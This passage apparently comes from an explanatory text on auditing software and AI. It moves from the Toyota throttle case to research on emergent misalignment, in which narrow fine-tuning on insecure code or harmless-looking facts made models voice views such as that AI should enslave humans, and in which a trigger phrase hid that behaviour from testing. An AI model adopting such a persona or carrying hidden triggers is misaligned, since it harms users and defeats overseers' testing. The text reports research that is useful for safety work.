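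Reading the code showed that Task X both controlled the throttle and ran checks on it. The plaintiffs' experts also used the code to identify a specific failure to test. When they deliberately stopped the task in a real Camry, the driver lost control of the throttle. But reading the code couldn't show that a bit had changed in Jean Bookout's car in 2007, because such an error leaves no trace once the engine restarts. Toyota denied that its software was to blame. The jury found the company liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. Civil jurors decide what is more likely than not, so their verdict is weaker than proof that a bit changed.

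The experts could at least argue about particular tasks and checks. A contract could have required the throttle to close within a stated time if any single task stopped. The design Barr described would violate that contract, and an auditor could show this without knowing what caused any crash.

### Emergent misalignment

In a language model, training that looks harmless can produce an interaction effect. Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole but doesn't disclose the hole. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI.

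They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions selected for the main test, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably closer to what a user would see. In a version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% for some models.

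The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That copy did not become misaligned, so the code alone doesn't explain the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on how the examples combine with what the model had already learned about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code.

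An auditor who read all 6,000 examples would have found the security holes but no instruction to praise the enslavement of humanity. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and didn't identify him, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would have passed them all. The trained model still took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

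Testing the finished model can also miss misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained one version of a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally when it was absent.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%, which makes it look less like an accident of one dataset. They also produced it in a model with 14 billion weights by training a single rank-one change, like those that ROME makes. So even a change to a tiny part of the weights can affect behaviour on more than one subject. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other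 subjects. Without that penalty, training produced the general change more easily than the narrow one.

Some of this research gives an auditor something specific to check. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a feature associated with toxic characters, in fiction and elsewhere, was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Training on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment. But the researchers found the feature after they knew about the behaviour, and the next surprising combination may involve a different feature.

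### Boundaries inside a network

The designer of a program can declare that the lending rules may read the credit record but not the applicant's postcode, and the operating system can enforce that restriction. In an ordinary language model, nobody declares which weights may be used for which subject, and training uses whatever connections reduce the error.

A network's architecture can still rule out some interactions. For example, the attention mask in X's ranking model stops candidate posts from attending to each other, whatever the weights are, because the designers knew in advance which inputs to keep apart. Designers couldn't separate a language model's coding advice from its opinions about humanity in this way, because both are text and depend on much of the same knowledge.

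Daniel Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for boundaries that training creates by itself. They divided small networks into groups of neurons and found that many trained networks separate more cleanly than chance would produce. The separation is only partial, however, and connections still run between the groups. An auditor can't treat a group as a module until someone finds out what passes through those connections.

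Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024) tried to create the boundaries during training. In their method, gradient routing, the developer chooses which weights each kind of training example may change. For example, if only one region of the network can learn from texts about viruses, deleting that region should remove most of what the network learned from them. They showed this on fairly small models. Such a region is the closest thing so far to a declared module in a trained network, and an auditor can test it by deleting it and measuring what knowledge remains. But the other weights still learn from all the other texts, some of which may mention viruses.
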